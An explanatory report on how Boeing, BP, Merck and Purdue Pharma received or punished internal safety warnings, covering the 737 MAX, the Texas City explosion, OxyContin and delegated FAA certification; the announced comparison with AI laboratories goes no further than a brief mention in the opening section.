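# How companies under commercial pressure silence safety objections: Boeing, BP, Merck, Purdue and the AI laboratories

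## The four companies and what counts as suppressing dissent

A company suppresses internal dissent on safety when it ignores staff who warn of a danger in its products or operations, or punishes them for it. Some of the best-documented examples come from the aircraft maker Boeing, the oil company BP and the drug makers Merck and Purdue Pharma. At each company, people close to the work raised concerns before the public knew of the harm, while the company had strong commercial reasons to carry on. Prosecutors, regulators and congressional committees later obtained many of the internal records. The same problem now arises at AI laboratories, where some employees object to releases on safety grounds while their employers compete to release products first.

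### The products, the harm and the pressure

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and positioned differently, which made the aircraft unstable in some flight conditions. To correct this, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, most of whom did not know it existed. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, false readings from that sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 aboard.

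Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus, whose A320neo competed for the same customers. A single 2011 order from Lion Air, for 230 aircraft including 201 MAXes, was worth $22 billion. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes extensive efforts to cut costs, hold the schedule and keep the production line moving, and identifies several instances where those efforts put safety at risk. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules, and the committee's staff took this as evidence that the rules were flawed.

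Boeing also had trouble with the 787 Dreamliner, which the FAA had earlier grounded after fires in its lithium-ion batteries. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), also written by Democratic staff, traced quality problems in the 787's supply chain to schedule pressure on production staff. In January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused door opening, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but attention shifted from how Boeing had designed the MAX to how it was building it.

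BP's pressure came from a run of takeovers. John Browne, chief executive from 1995, bought the American oil company Amoco for $61 billion in 1998 and had added ARCO and four other companies by mid-2001. BP already had more debt than usual, so Browne absorbed the new businesses by cutting jobs and costs, according to ProPublica's *Furious Growth and Cost Cuts Led To BP Accidents Past and Present* (2010). The Amoco merger alone saved $2 billion.

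BP acquired the refinery at Texas City, Texas, with Amoco. It set a target of cutting the refinery's budget by 25 percent in 1999 and by another 25 percent in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. On 23 March 2005 operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid shot out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded, killing 15 contract workers in and around nearby trailers and injuring 180 other people. BP had considered replacing that type of equipment in 2002 and held off. "Bank $150k in savings now," management wrote in an internal email that ProPublica obtained. The explosion cost more than $1.5 billion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), which drew on 370 interviews and over 30,000 documents, concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe.

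Two serious pipeline spills followed in 2006 at BP's Prudhoe Bay oilfield in Alaska. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. BP's size does not explain its record. ProPublica counted 364 sizeable spills of oil, chemicals or waste by BP in Alaska between 2000 and mid-2010, against 107 by ConocoPhillips, while BP's output was a little less than twice as large. Robert Dudley, who became BP's chief executive after the Gulf disaster, said he did not believe BP was an unsafe company.

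Merck sold Vioxx, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis, as easier on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs. US regulators approved it in 1999, shortly after Celebrex, which competed for the same patients, had reached the market. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after patients taking it in one of the company's own trials had more heart attacks and strokes than patients taking a placebo. Heart attacks are common at the ages when people take arthritis drugs, so a doctor looking at a single patient could seldom tell whether Vioxx was to blame, and the danger showed up only in comparisons of large groups.

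Purdue depended heavily on OxyContin, a tablet that releases the opioid oxycodone slowly over 12 hours. The drug went on sale in 1996, and by 2001 it brought in more than $1 billion a year and made up 90 percent of Purdue's prescription sales, according to *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a study by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Purdue estimated that its sales representatives' bonuses tied to OxyContin rose from about $1 million in 1996 to about $40 million in 2001. That year, the average sales representative earned a $71,500 bonus on top of a $55,000 salary.

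Users found that crushing the tablet defeated the slow release. Starting in 2000, reports of abuse, addiction and overdose spread outward from rural areas, mostly in Appalachia, and by February 2002 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had verified 146 deaths involving OxyContin over the previous two years. Purdue Pharma responded to the GAO's study by pointing out that the auditors had not established a correlation between its marketing and the abuse. That is accurate, but the GAO had not tested whether abuse followed the drug's availability, because the data on abuse were too poor.

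Guilty pleas in two criminal cases establish some of Purdue's conduct. In May 2007 an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to a felony for marketing OxyContin, with intent to mislead, as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. The company and the executives agreed to pay a total of $634.5 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007). In November 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three felony conspiracies, admitting that it had misled the DEA about its efforts to keep opioids away from abusers and had paid kickbacks to get more prescriptions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, the deception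 of the DEA lasted from May 2007, the month of the first guilty plea, until at least March 2017. The civil claims that Purdue settled alongside the 2020 plea remain allegations, except where its admissions cover them.

A federal court sentenced Purdue on 28 April 2026 to a fine of $3.544 billion and a forfeiture of $2 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. The department agreed to credit up to $1.775 billion of the forfeiture against what state, local and tribal governments receive through the bankruptcy, and it expected to collect only $225 million in all, according to KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026), which cited Reuters.

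Purdue's bankruptcy, which began in 2019, ended three days after the sentencing. Purdue stopped operating on 1 May 2026 and was succeeded by Knoa Pharma, under a $7.4 billion settlement described in NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor* (2026). The Sackler family, who owned Purdue, are to pay about $6.5 billion over 15 years, and roughly $850 million of the settlement will go to individuals and families harmed by addiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. Creditors who accepted a smaller payment could refuse to release the Sacklers from legal claims. For those who refused, the court's bar on suing Purdue's related parties lapsed on 1 May, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date* (2026).

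### Dissent, whistleblowing, retaliation and sidelining

Internal dissent is a safety objection that someone raises inside the organisation they work for. A whistleblower is an insider who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Many whistleblowing laws cover reports made only inside the company, so a memo to a manager can be both dissent and whistleblowing.

Retaliation is harm done to a worker because they made a report, and it ranges from a poor review or a transfer to dismissal. The cause is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always offer another reason, such as a reorganisation, and sometimes that reason is true. Sidelining means removing an objector from the decision, by reassignment or exclusion, without dismissing them. It can be a form of retaliation, but it is harder to prove, since the objector may keep the same pay and title and only be left out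 of meetings.

### When rejecting a warning is suppression

A company suppresses a safety objection when nobody with the power to change the decision considers it on its merits, or when the company punishes the person who raised it. Large projects generate objections all the time, and some are wrong. If a manager reads a warning, has someone competent check it and then decides to go ahead, the company has rejected the warning but not suppressed it, even if the decision turns out to be disastrous.

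Hindsight can make it hard to tell whether managers suppressed an objection or considered it and made a mistake. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate committee's staff that before the 787 entered service, an engineer at the agency told managers there that the aircraft's battery needed a fireproof enclosure. The FAA certified the aircraft without one, he said, and after the fires it required a steel containment box, as the engineer had first proposed. The engineer was right, but that alone doesn't tell us whether the managers had studied the objection and misjudged it or had never looked at it properly. To know that, one needs to find out who read it and what reasons they gave at the time.

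Sometimes a company's records show its reasons. Purdue's sales staff had been using a journal article to persuade doctors that patients on low doses of OxyContin could stop abruptly without withdrawal symptoms. In February 2001 the company received a review of the underlying study that listed eleven patients with possible withdrawal symptoms. According to the statement of facts in the 2007 case, supervisors and employees decided the next month not to write up the findings, out of concern that they might "add to the current negative press." The review was a finding rather than an objection, but the example shows what to look for in a company's reasons. Purdue's stated reason concerned publicity and had no bearing on whether the review was correct.

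The Boeing evidence is often less clear. In 2016 a Boeing employee raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which turned out to be central to the crashes. The House committee's staff wrote that colleagues either dismissed such concerns or did not thoroughly investigate them. Dismissing a concern after proper analysis would count as weighing it, even if the outcome was bad, but failing to investigate it would not.

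Punishing an employee for raising a warning counts as suppression even when the company has weighed the warning fairly, and even when the warning was mistaken, because colleagues who see an objector lose a job may keep their own doubts to themselves. This chilling effect may stop someone from raising a later warning that is correct.

### Who the dissenters were

At Boeing the objectors were mostly engineers and production managers. Seven people agreed to be named in the Senate committee's report: two Boeing engineers, a former Boeing senior manager, three FAA engineers and one engineer from the engine maker GE Aviation. Some Boeing engineers also had divided loyalties, because under delegated certification a company's own employees approve its designs on the regulator's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing engineers did this work in early 2021, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 25 engineers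 and technical project managers. The employee who raised the MCAS concerns in 2016 held one of these roles and did not pass the concerns on to the FAA.

BP's dissenters were largely maintenance and inspection workers, who could see the corrosion firsthand. Jeanne Pascal, an Environmental Protection Agency lawyer who dealt with BP for 12 years, told ProPublica that 35 to 40 people came to her about the company, compared with the one, two or three who might come forward in another case. Some dissenters were senior, and the manager of the Texas City refinery was among those who warned top executives before the explosion.

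In Merck's case, the doubts came from scientists who worked on drug trials and from university academics. The academics did not work for Merck, so their criticism does not count as internal dissent, and Merck could not fire them. At Purdue, the objectors were mostly sales and office staff. John Brownlee, the US attorney who prosecuted the 2007 case, said that members of Purdue's sales force had warned that people were abusing OxyContin. Sales staff generally had no training in addiction medicine, and Purdue was paying them to sell more of the drug.

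This limits comparisons between the companies. If a Boeing engineer were given a longer hearing than a Purdue sales representative, the reason might be a difference between the companies, but it might equally be the objector's standing, or that a design flaw is easier to demonstrate than a pattern of addiction across several states. It is safer to compare people within one company, or to look for treatment that recurs despite these differences.

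The four cases are also a biased sample. Investigators went through these companies' files because something terrible had happened. They had no reason to search the files of companies where managers listened and fixed the fault, or ignored a warning that turned out to be a false alarm. We can learn from the four cases how a company comes to disregard or punish a warning, but not how often companies do so.

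## How warnings at BP and Boeing were received and set aside

At both BP and Boeing, staff warned managers who had the power to act. The managers usually agreed with the warning, or objected to the cost of acting on it, and then kept to the budget or the schedule. They seldom argued that the warning was wrong.

### The Telos survey and the Texas City budget

By late 2004 the managers of BP's Texas City refinery had plenty of evidence that the plant was in poor condition. BP's auditors had told them so in September 2003, and the site's leader was disappointed because "many things have shown up before," according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). In March 2004 a furnace pipe ruptured, and the fire did $30 million of damage. The year before, an inspector had recommended examining that piping, but nobody did. When workers later found a section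 of it wearing thin, the refinery restarted the unit without repairing that section. BP's investigators, who included the refinery's maintenance manager, concluded that "Bad news is not encouraged." Three workers died in other accidents at the site that year.

The refinery's manager then commissioned a survey of the site's safety culture to establish the "brutal facts." Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people and delivered their report in January 2005. They named production pressure, lack of time and understaffing as the main causes of accidents, and found that the site rewarded meeting production and budget targets above all else. They credited the manager with a strong commitment to safety, but thought a lack of money to address severe hazards undermined it.

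The Telos consultants had seen other workplaces but had never met such "intensity of worry" about catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. A survey of this kind mostly records what people believe, and workers can misjudge a risk, but senior contractors also pointed out specific hazards that they would not have expected to find at other plants in the area. The consultants attributed the neglect to the fact that injuries to individuals counted for or against managers in their current posts, whereas the consequences of skimping on equipment might fall on a successor. Texas City had had nine plant managers since 1997.

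The refinery's leaders accepted the findings, and the manager called the evidence "strong and clear." But BP's refining executives had already called for the 25 percent budget cut for 2005. BP had commercial reasons to look for savings at Texas City. The refinery spent more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity, and a BP team had found that the refinery earned 10 percent of the company's refining profits while using 18 percent of the capital needed for environmental and safety compliance. Much of the recent increase in maintenance spending had gone on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, however, so it was not necessarily a sign of waste. The manager told the executives that the cut was too deep and asked them to restore the money for safety and maintenance, but he got back less than half of what they had cut.

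On 15 February 2005 the refinery's managers presented the Telos findings to two of BP's vice presidents for refining. They also covered the three deaths, the budget cut and the state of the equipment, whose availability they graded a D. They proposed that the executives restore another $41 million of the cut in the 2006 budget. The explosion came five weeks after the presentation, so the money would have arrived too late even if the executives had agreed that day.

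The manager reported that BP's refining executives were "very complimentary" about the site's progress, and that the group vice president had raised its bonus scores. On 15 March, the refinery's 2005 business plan for health and safety warned that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months." Two days later, the manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever," six days before the explosion on 23 March.

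Both statements make sense because BP judged safety mainly by injury rates, which mostly reflect common accidents such as falls. Process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks from the plant itself, has to be measured in other ways, because a refinery can go years with few injuries while its equipment decays. Injury rates at Texas City were improving, but the number of leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because the injury rates had improved.

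In August 2004 the process safety manager at BP's Texas City refinery told plant managers that the site accounted for over 90 percent of BP's refining losses from process safety incidents that year, or $136 million. A presentation to BP's refining leaders the next month classed the refinery as high risk. In 2004 the site completed 79 percent of the safety tasks it had set itself, down from 95 percent in 2002. The process safety manager traced the fall to 2003, when completing the tasks stopped counting towards bonuses.

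The refinery's managers had themselves made the warning less clear. In October 2004 BP's head of refining and its senior executive team saw a presentation from the site that included pictures of the workers who had died. It attributed the problem mainly to workers' casual attitude to rules and proposed closer compliance and discipline. An executive who had seen only that presentation could have believed that the site was dealing with the problem. The February presentation addressed money and equipment much more directly.

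The Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP's executives had ordered the 2005 cut despite the accidents of 2004, and that managers at the refinery often failed to investigate incidents effectively or correct their causes. BP also commissioned a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to look at all five of its US refineries. The panel's remit did not include the root causes of the explosion, the Board noted, but the panel found "apparent complacency toward serious process safety risks at each refinery," according to ProPublica. This suggests that the managers at Texas City were not unusual within BP. When ProPublica sent BP more than 30 questions in 2010, the company replied with three paragraphs announcing a new safety division that would report directly to the chief executive. By April 2025 the Board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations, according to AIHA's *On 20th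 Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

### Curtis Ewbank and synthetic airspeed

The dispute at Boeing began with a proposal to add a safety feature called synthetic airspeed. An airliner normally works out its speed by comparing the pressure of the oncoming air, which enters small tubes on the nose, with the pressure of the surrounding atmosphere. If part of that system fails, the pilots lose their speed reading and may stall the aircraft. Synthetic airspeed provides a backup estimate from the aircraft's GPS ground speed, the last known wind, the direction the nose is pointing and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Because the calculation needs the angle of attack, it can also reveal that an angle-of-attack sensor has failed. Boeing had already put a version on the 787.

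Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who worked on cockpit systems, was among those who wanted synthetic airspeed on the 737 MAX. In March 2014 Boeing engineers proposed eight design changes to prevent accidents in which pilots lose control. Such accidents and incidents had killed 1,493 people aboard Boeing aircraft between 2002 and 2011. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, the engineers recommended synthetic airspeed for both the MAX and the previous 737. They pointed out that the 737 was the only Boeing model on which pilots could not replace false air data on a display with correct data.

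The main objection was about training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX with only "Level B" training, which they could do through lectures or on a computer, without time in a flight simulator. In February 2013 one of Boeing's technical pilots wrote that synthetic airspeed would drastically change an emergency checklist that pilots have to memorise. He added that making it standard would "likely jeopardize" the Level B goal.

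After the crashes, Ewbank filed an internal ethics complaint. He alleged that managers had twice rejected synthetic airspeed because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact," and that the MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, had then rejected it a third time for the same reasons, according to the news site HeraldNet. Boeing gave the complaint to the Justice Department, which was conducting a criminal investigation, according to Gizmodo's *Boeing Engineer Filed Ethics Complaint*. Ewbank had resigned in protest in 2015 and returned in 2018. In a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-588*, he alleged that before he left, his manager had told him, "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

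Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX programme, told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not heard of the proposal until it appeared in the press. He said that Boeing had a very detailed process for judging changes, and that it turned some down because of schedule, cost or "functionality that wasn't required." That is reasonable, since an aircraft maker cannot add every feature its engineers suggest, and extra training costs airlines money. But in the documents the committee quotes, some employees describe the safety benefit and others the effect on training, and nobody compares the two. It is therefore hard to tell whether Boeing weighed the safety benefit against the cost or considered only the cost.

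Ewbank believes that synthetic airspeed might have prevented the crashes, according to HeraldNet's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*. The House committee's staff thought only that it might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed. They noted that the Ethiopian Airlines pilots diagnosed the problem correctly without it and still crashed. Ewbank was right that the 737 handled false sensor data badly, but when he proposed synthetic airspeed he was not predicting what MCAS would do.

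### Why MCAS relied on one sensor

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, partly because of the 737's old computer design. Only one flight computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it read a single sensor, according to a statement submitted to the U.S. Senate hearing.

MCAS had also started out much weaker. It originally acted only at high speed, in conditions airline pilots seldom meet, and could move the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down, by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and allowed it to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing kept the single sensor, although the version of MCAS on its Air Force tanker used at least two.

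Boeing may have thought one sensor acceptable because it expected pilots to correct any mistake. Its documents gave about four seconds as a typical pilot reaction time when MCAS activated wrongly. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic."

In December 2015 a Boeing employee who approved designs on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures." In June 2016 another employee asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately." Both crashes showed that this was false. An engineer also asked that month whether the repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight the system and over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, as happened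 on both flights.

The employee who asked about faulty readings received a substantive answer, but a simple test could have shown that it was wrong. When Gates, Miletich and colleagues at *The Seattle Times* asked Boeing about MCAS in March 2019, the company replied that the FAA had considered the system's final configuration when it certified the aircraft. Boeing has since redesigned MCAS to use both sensors.

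### Ed Pierson's request to stop the production line

Ed Pierson knew nothing of MCAS, but he warned Boeing about how it was building the MAX. He was a former naval officer and a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, to say that 38 unfinished aircraft were standing outside the factory, that the workforce was exhausted, and that schedule pressure was leading employees to bypass established procedures. Based on his own observations and 30 years' experience in aviation safety, he feared that they would build hidden defects into the aircraft, and he recommended halting the line until the factory had caught up.

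Campbell answered early the next morning. He agreed that tired people should not be building aircraft and wrote that quality came before the schedule. Pierson had to email again and wait more than five weeks for a meeting, which took place on 18 July. There he said that the armed forces would stop work if they saw problems like these. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Campbell later wrote to Pierson that he was already taking action, but gave no specifics.

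A halt would have been expensive. The House committee's staff cited an estimate that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, which comes to $624 million to $780 million a month at the peak production rate. Boeing would have recovered much of that later, since a pause would delay deliveries but wouldn't necessarily cancel them. But *The Seattle Times* reported in September 2018 that managers flatly refused when other groups at the factory asked about a pause, telling them it would hurt suppliers, airlines and Boeing's share price too badly.

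Pierson retired early in August because he thought Boeing was not taking the problems seriously enough. After the Lion Air crash in October he tried to reach the company's investigators, and in December he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. A Boeing lawyer called him in January 2019. On 19 February Pierson wrote to every member of the board, asking them to look into the factory and share his concerns with the accident investigators. None replied, and the second crash came less than three weeks later.

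Muilenburg told Congress that Pierson had "raised some good concerns." He said Boeing had reviewed each work location, added quality checks, found that it had already dealt with some of the issues, and told Pierson so. Boeing did this review only after Pierson had left, and he denies that anyone told him what it found. Muilenburg also said Boeing had not slowed production in response to the 2018 warning. Boeing cut the rate to 42 aircraft a month after the second crash and suspended production in January 2020, when about 400 undelivered aircraft had piled up.

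The House committee's staff found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash, and Pierson says he knows of none that did. The crashes did not prove him right, though people often tell his story as if they had. His complaint against Boeing depends on what its managers knew about the factory in the summer of 2018 and what they did about it.

### Hindsight and what a memo is worth

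The FAA engineer's warning about the 787's battery looks much stronger because the predicted fires happened. The engineer had reported a risk of "catastrophic failure due to uncontrolled fire," according to Michael Collins's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's report. If the batteries had never caught fire, the Senate's staff would probably never have heard of the proposal for a fireproof enclosure, and the engineer might have seemed overcautious.

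A made-up example shows how much this matters. Imagine 1,000 large engineering projects, of which 10 will end in disaster. Someone writes an alarming memo in 9 of those 10. But people also write alarming memos in 30 percent of the 990 projects that end safely, which is 297 of them. A manager who receives such a memo is therefore running one of 306 projects, 9 of which will fail. By Bayes' rule:

P(disaster | memo) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 0.03

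The memo should raise the manager's estimate of the chance of disaster from 1 percent to about 3 percent. An investigator who opens the files after a disaster will find such a memo nine times out of ten, and may conclude that the manager should have seen the disaster coming, even though about 97 percent of projects with such a memo end safely.

A 3 percent chance of killing people is still far too high to ignore, and a manager can usually find out more. Suppose, in this invented example, that a competent engineer investigates each memo, finds a serious fault in 80 percent of the doomed projects, and wrongly reports one in 5 percent of the safe ones. That gives about 7 correct alarms and 15 false ones. The chance of disaster is now about 33 percent for a project with a bad result and about 0.6 percent for one with a clean result, which is lower than before anyone wrote the memo. A manager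 can reasonably go ahead after a clean result, though that decision will occasionally be wrong. Without the check, the manager can't tell which group the project belongs to. So a single memo may not justify stopping a project, but it will often justify a check, which costs much less.

Further memos raise the estimate only if they bring new evidence. In the example, a second, independent memo as informative as the first would raise the estimated chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 8 percent. If the second memo only repeated worries its writer had heard from the first writer, the estimate should hardly change.

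At Texas City the evidence came from several sources that were at least partly independent. BP's auditors, the investigators of the furnace fire and the Telos consultants had each examined the site themselves, and the count of leaks did not depend on anyone's opinion. The forecast that someone would be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months was in line with its record. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years, about one every 16 months. An executive could not fairly have called the forecast alarmist, though it did not predict an explosion that would kill 15 people.

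In the five years before the explosion, operators had filled the tower above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and none of those start-ups had ended in disaster. Nobody had used this record to judge the practice tolerable, because the operators did not report the overfilling and the managers did not review the computer records that showed it. The refinery's leaders had also accepted the Telos findings, so they could hardly claim that they had mistaken a true warning for a false alarm. The best defence left to them and to BP's executives is that they believed that stricter discipline would be enough or that the repairs could wait.

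The best evidence that managers rejected a warning reasonably would be an analysis of the danger written at the time by someone competent. For synthetic airspeed, that would be a document from 2013 to 2015 comparing the accidents the system might prevent with the cost of the extra training. If Boeing had one and the training cost was clearly out of proportion to the benefit, its decision was defensible even though two aircraft later crashed. In Pierson's case, it would help to know whether Campbell looked at defect counts, overtime and skipped procedures that summer, and what he would have accepted as grounds for stopping the line.

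It also helps to know how a company treated warnings that no accident followed. Investigators could take every safety objection that staff filed over several years, remove any sign of what happened later, and ask outside engineers whether each one got a proper answer. If the company had checked most of them carefully, a fatal mistake among them would look like bad luck or bad judgement. If it had answered most of them as Campbell answered Pierson, by agreeing and changing little, then the crash or explosion exposed neglect that was already normal practice.

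## How objectors were punished and why colleagues stayed silent

Curtis Ewbank resigned from Boeing and Ed Pierson retired, so neither lost a job for objecting. Others at Boeing, BP and their contractors say they were punished for their warnings, with penalties ranging from losing an assignment to being shut out of the industry.

### From a lost assignment to a lost career

Martin Bickeboeller joined Boeing in 1987. From 2008 to 2011 he was the senior specialist responsible for checking that suppliers built the 787 to specification. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the wing in Japan. Bickeboeller found that parts Boeing's engineers had listed for it were sometimes missing from the manufacturing parts list or from the wing itself. In 2009 he filed internal complaints about wings and fuselage sections from several suppliers. By his account, Boeing's ethics investigation of the Mitsubishi wings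 concluded that nobody had to follow the procedures until the FAA issued the 787's production certificate.

The FAA issued that certificate in August 2011. Before then, Boeing had removed Bickeboeller from the 787 programme, and it also gave him poor performance reviews, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. He said removals from assignments happened whenever the rules clashed with the schedule for delivering major sections, and increased once further violations endangered the certificate.

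In 2014 he complained to the FAA about another of the suppliers, Alenia Aermacchi of Italy. The FAA investigated, confirmed his allegations and gave Boeing a plan of corrections. The evidence about why he was removed is weaker, consisting of his own account and the timing. He was still a senior engineer at Boeing in 2021, when defects in parts from some of the same suppliers were disrupting production of the 787.

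A poor review can also include a threat of dismissal. Richard Kucera, an engineer at GE Aviation, inspected engines on the FAA's behalf, including the GE9X for Boeing's 777X. He identified 20 to 30 discrepancies that GE had to resolve before it could begin approved production of the engine. In March 2021 GE put him on a "coaching plan" and warned that it might dismiss him if his performance did not improve. Kucera told colleagues that his supervisor had threatened him for potentially jeopardising the engine's schedule. The plan, which he gave to the Senate Commerce Committee, documents the threat of dismissal. GE's motive is less certain, because it attributed the plan to two "significant performance issues." Kucera took these to mean that GE was holding him responsible for the condition of the engines he was supposed to inspect impartially.

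In Alaska, employees of Acuren, a contractor that inspected BP's pipelines for corrosion, alleged that someone was altering the corrosion data after inspections. They said managers had demoted at least one person who reported this and had put letters of reprimand in the files of others, according to Leopold, in *Employees Say BP's Ombudsman's Office Neglected Their Safety, Retaliation Concerns*. The employees spoke anonymously, and their claims remain allegations. BP's spokesman declined to discuss individual cases, citing the workers' privacy, but said that BP had investigated, was investigating or would investigate every concern, and that it expected Acuren to handle concerns better.

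In early 2004 Marc Kovac, a BP mechanic and union member, telephoned Jeanne Pascal at the Environmental Protection Agency and told her that workers on the oilfield who complained had been fired. He also described serious corrosion and said that BP was manipulating inspection reports to make the pipelines look sound. When BP settled an earlier pollution case, it had promised the agency that it would not punish employees who reported environmental concerns.

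Pascal demanded an investigation, and late that year BP's lawyers at Vinson & Elkins showed the agency their findings. The lawyers criticized BP in some respects but had found no evidence of fraud in the corrosion data, ProPublica reported. Pascal still expected an accident. She went to the agency's criminal investigators and then to the Justice Department, and both told her they could do nothing until a crime or an accident had occurred. In March 2006 a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay spilled more than 200,000 gallons of oil. The spill confirmed the workers' warnings about corrosion but did not prove their claims about fraud and firings.

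The best-documented dismissal is that of Stuart Sneed, a pipeline safety technician at Acuren. In late 2005 he reported a corroded high-pressure gas line to Paul Flaherty, an investigator who heard concerns from BP's Alaskan workers in confidence. Flaherty checked the inspection results and agreed that the line needed immediate attention. In 2006 Flaherty and a lawyer, Billie Garde, concluded that Sneed's claim of retaliation was justified and that technicians had falsified inspection data. Vinson & Elkins had found no evidence of such fraud two years earlier, but the two inquiries may have examined different data.

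Acuren dismissed Sneed in 2007 for a safety violation that Leopold calls bogus. Sneed fought a costly legal battle to get his job back and lost. Flaherty said in 2010 that the oil and gas industry had "blacklisted" Sneed, who had been out of work since his dismissal. The 2006 findings don't show why Acuren dismissed him a year later, but they make its stated reason harder to accept. The only evidence for the blacklisting is Flaherty's word. Companies rarely explain why they turn down an applicant, so a blacklist can be as hard to prove as a retaliatory reassignment.

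### Paid by Boeing, acting for the FAA

Like Kucera, more than 1,000 people at Boeing do certification work delegated by the FAA, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the 2024 report of an expert panel that Congress ordered. They are called unit members because they belong to the Boeing unit that does this work.

US law allows the FAA to certify a design only if it finds that the design meets the safety standards, but the agency can delegate the examination and testing. For a Boeing aircraft the process runs roughly like this:

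1. Boeing applies for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, and proposes how it will show that the design complies with each rule.
2. The FAA decides which findings of compliance to make itself and which to leave to Boeing's unit members.
3. For each delegated finding, a unit member reviews the design data or witnesses the test, and then decides on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies.
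4. The FAA office that oversees Boeing makes the remaining findings and checks that the unit as a whole is following its approved procedures.
5. The FAA issues the certificate.

The second step can leave the agency little to examine directly. Michael Collins, the former FAA engineer, said FAA managers pushed to delegate 95 percent of the 787's certification.

In the third step, unit members are legally separate from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must make sure that their other duties do not interfere with their work for the FAA. But that work may be only part of a unit member's job, and the rest is ordinary work for Boeing. A company supervisor decides the engineer's pay and career path, and takes part in the annual assessment of how well the engineer does the FAA's work.

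An engineer who finds that an aircraft due for delivery does not comply can refuse to approve it, but this delays the delivery immediately, and everyone knows who caused the delay. If the engineer approves the aircraft, there will probably be no accident, and nobody may ever review the decision. The engineer therefore has a personal reason to approve doubtful cases, even if no manager makes a threat.

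Manufacturers' engineers also did this kind of work under an older system, so the conflict of interest is not new. But the FAA used to appoint each engineer individually, usually for a year at a time, and assign an FAA engineer with similar expertise to monitor their work. If the FAA engineer was dissatisfied, the agency could let the appointment lapse. Under a 2005 rule, the FAA instead authorises the company, which selects the engineers. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009.

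The union that represents the FAA's engineers had objected that less detailed oversight would eventually make flying less safe. The FAA countered that its staff would be free for "tasks more critical to safety," and that the delegated unit would be independent of the departments whose work it reviewed. Collins pointed out to the Senate Commerce Committee's staff that the FAA had certified the 757, 767, 777 and 747-400 under the older system with fewer engineers of its own. Those aircraft had less complicated software than today's, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

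Michael Dostert, an FAA engineer, told the committee that Boeing required unit members to get permission before contacting the FAA, where a member under pressure might look for support. FAA staff told the expert panel that in some cases Boeing had reached an agreement with FAA managers that overruled both the unit member and the agency's oversight team, without consulting either. In 2020 Congress restored parts of the older system. The FAA must now approve each unit member and assign them a safety adviser.

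### What Boeing's engineers told investigators

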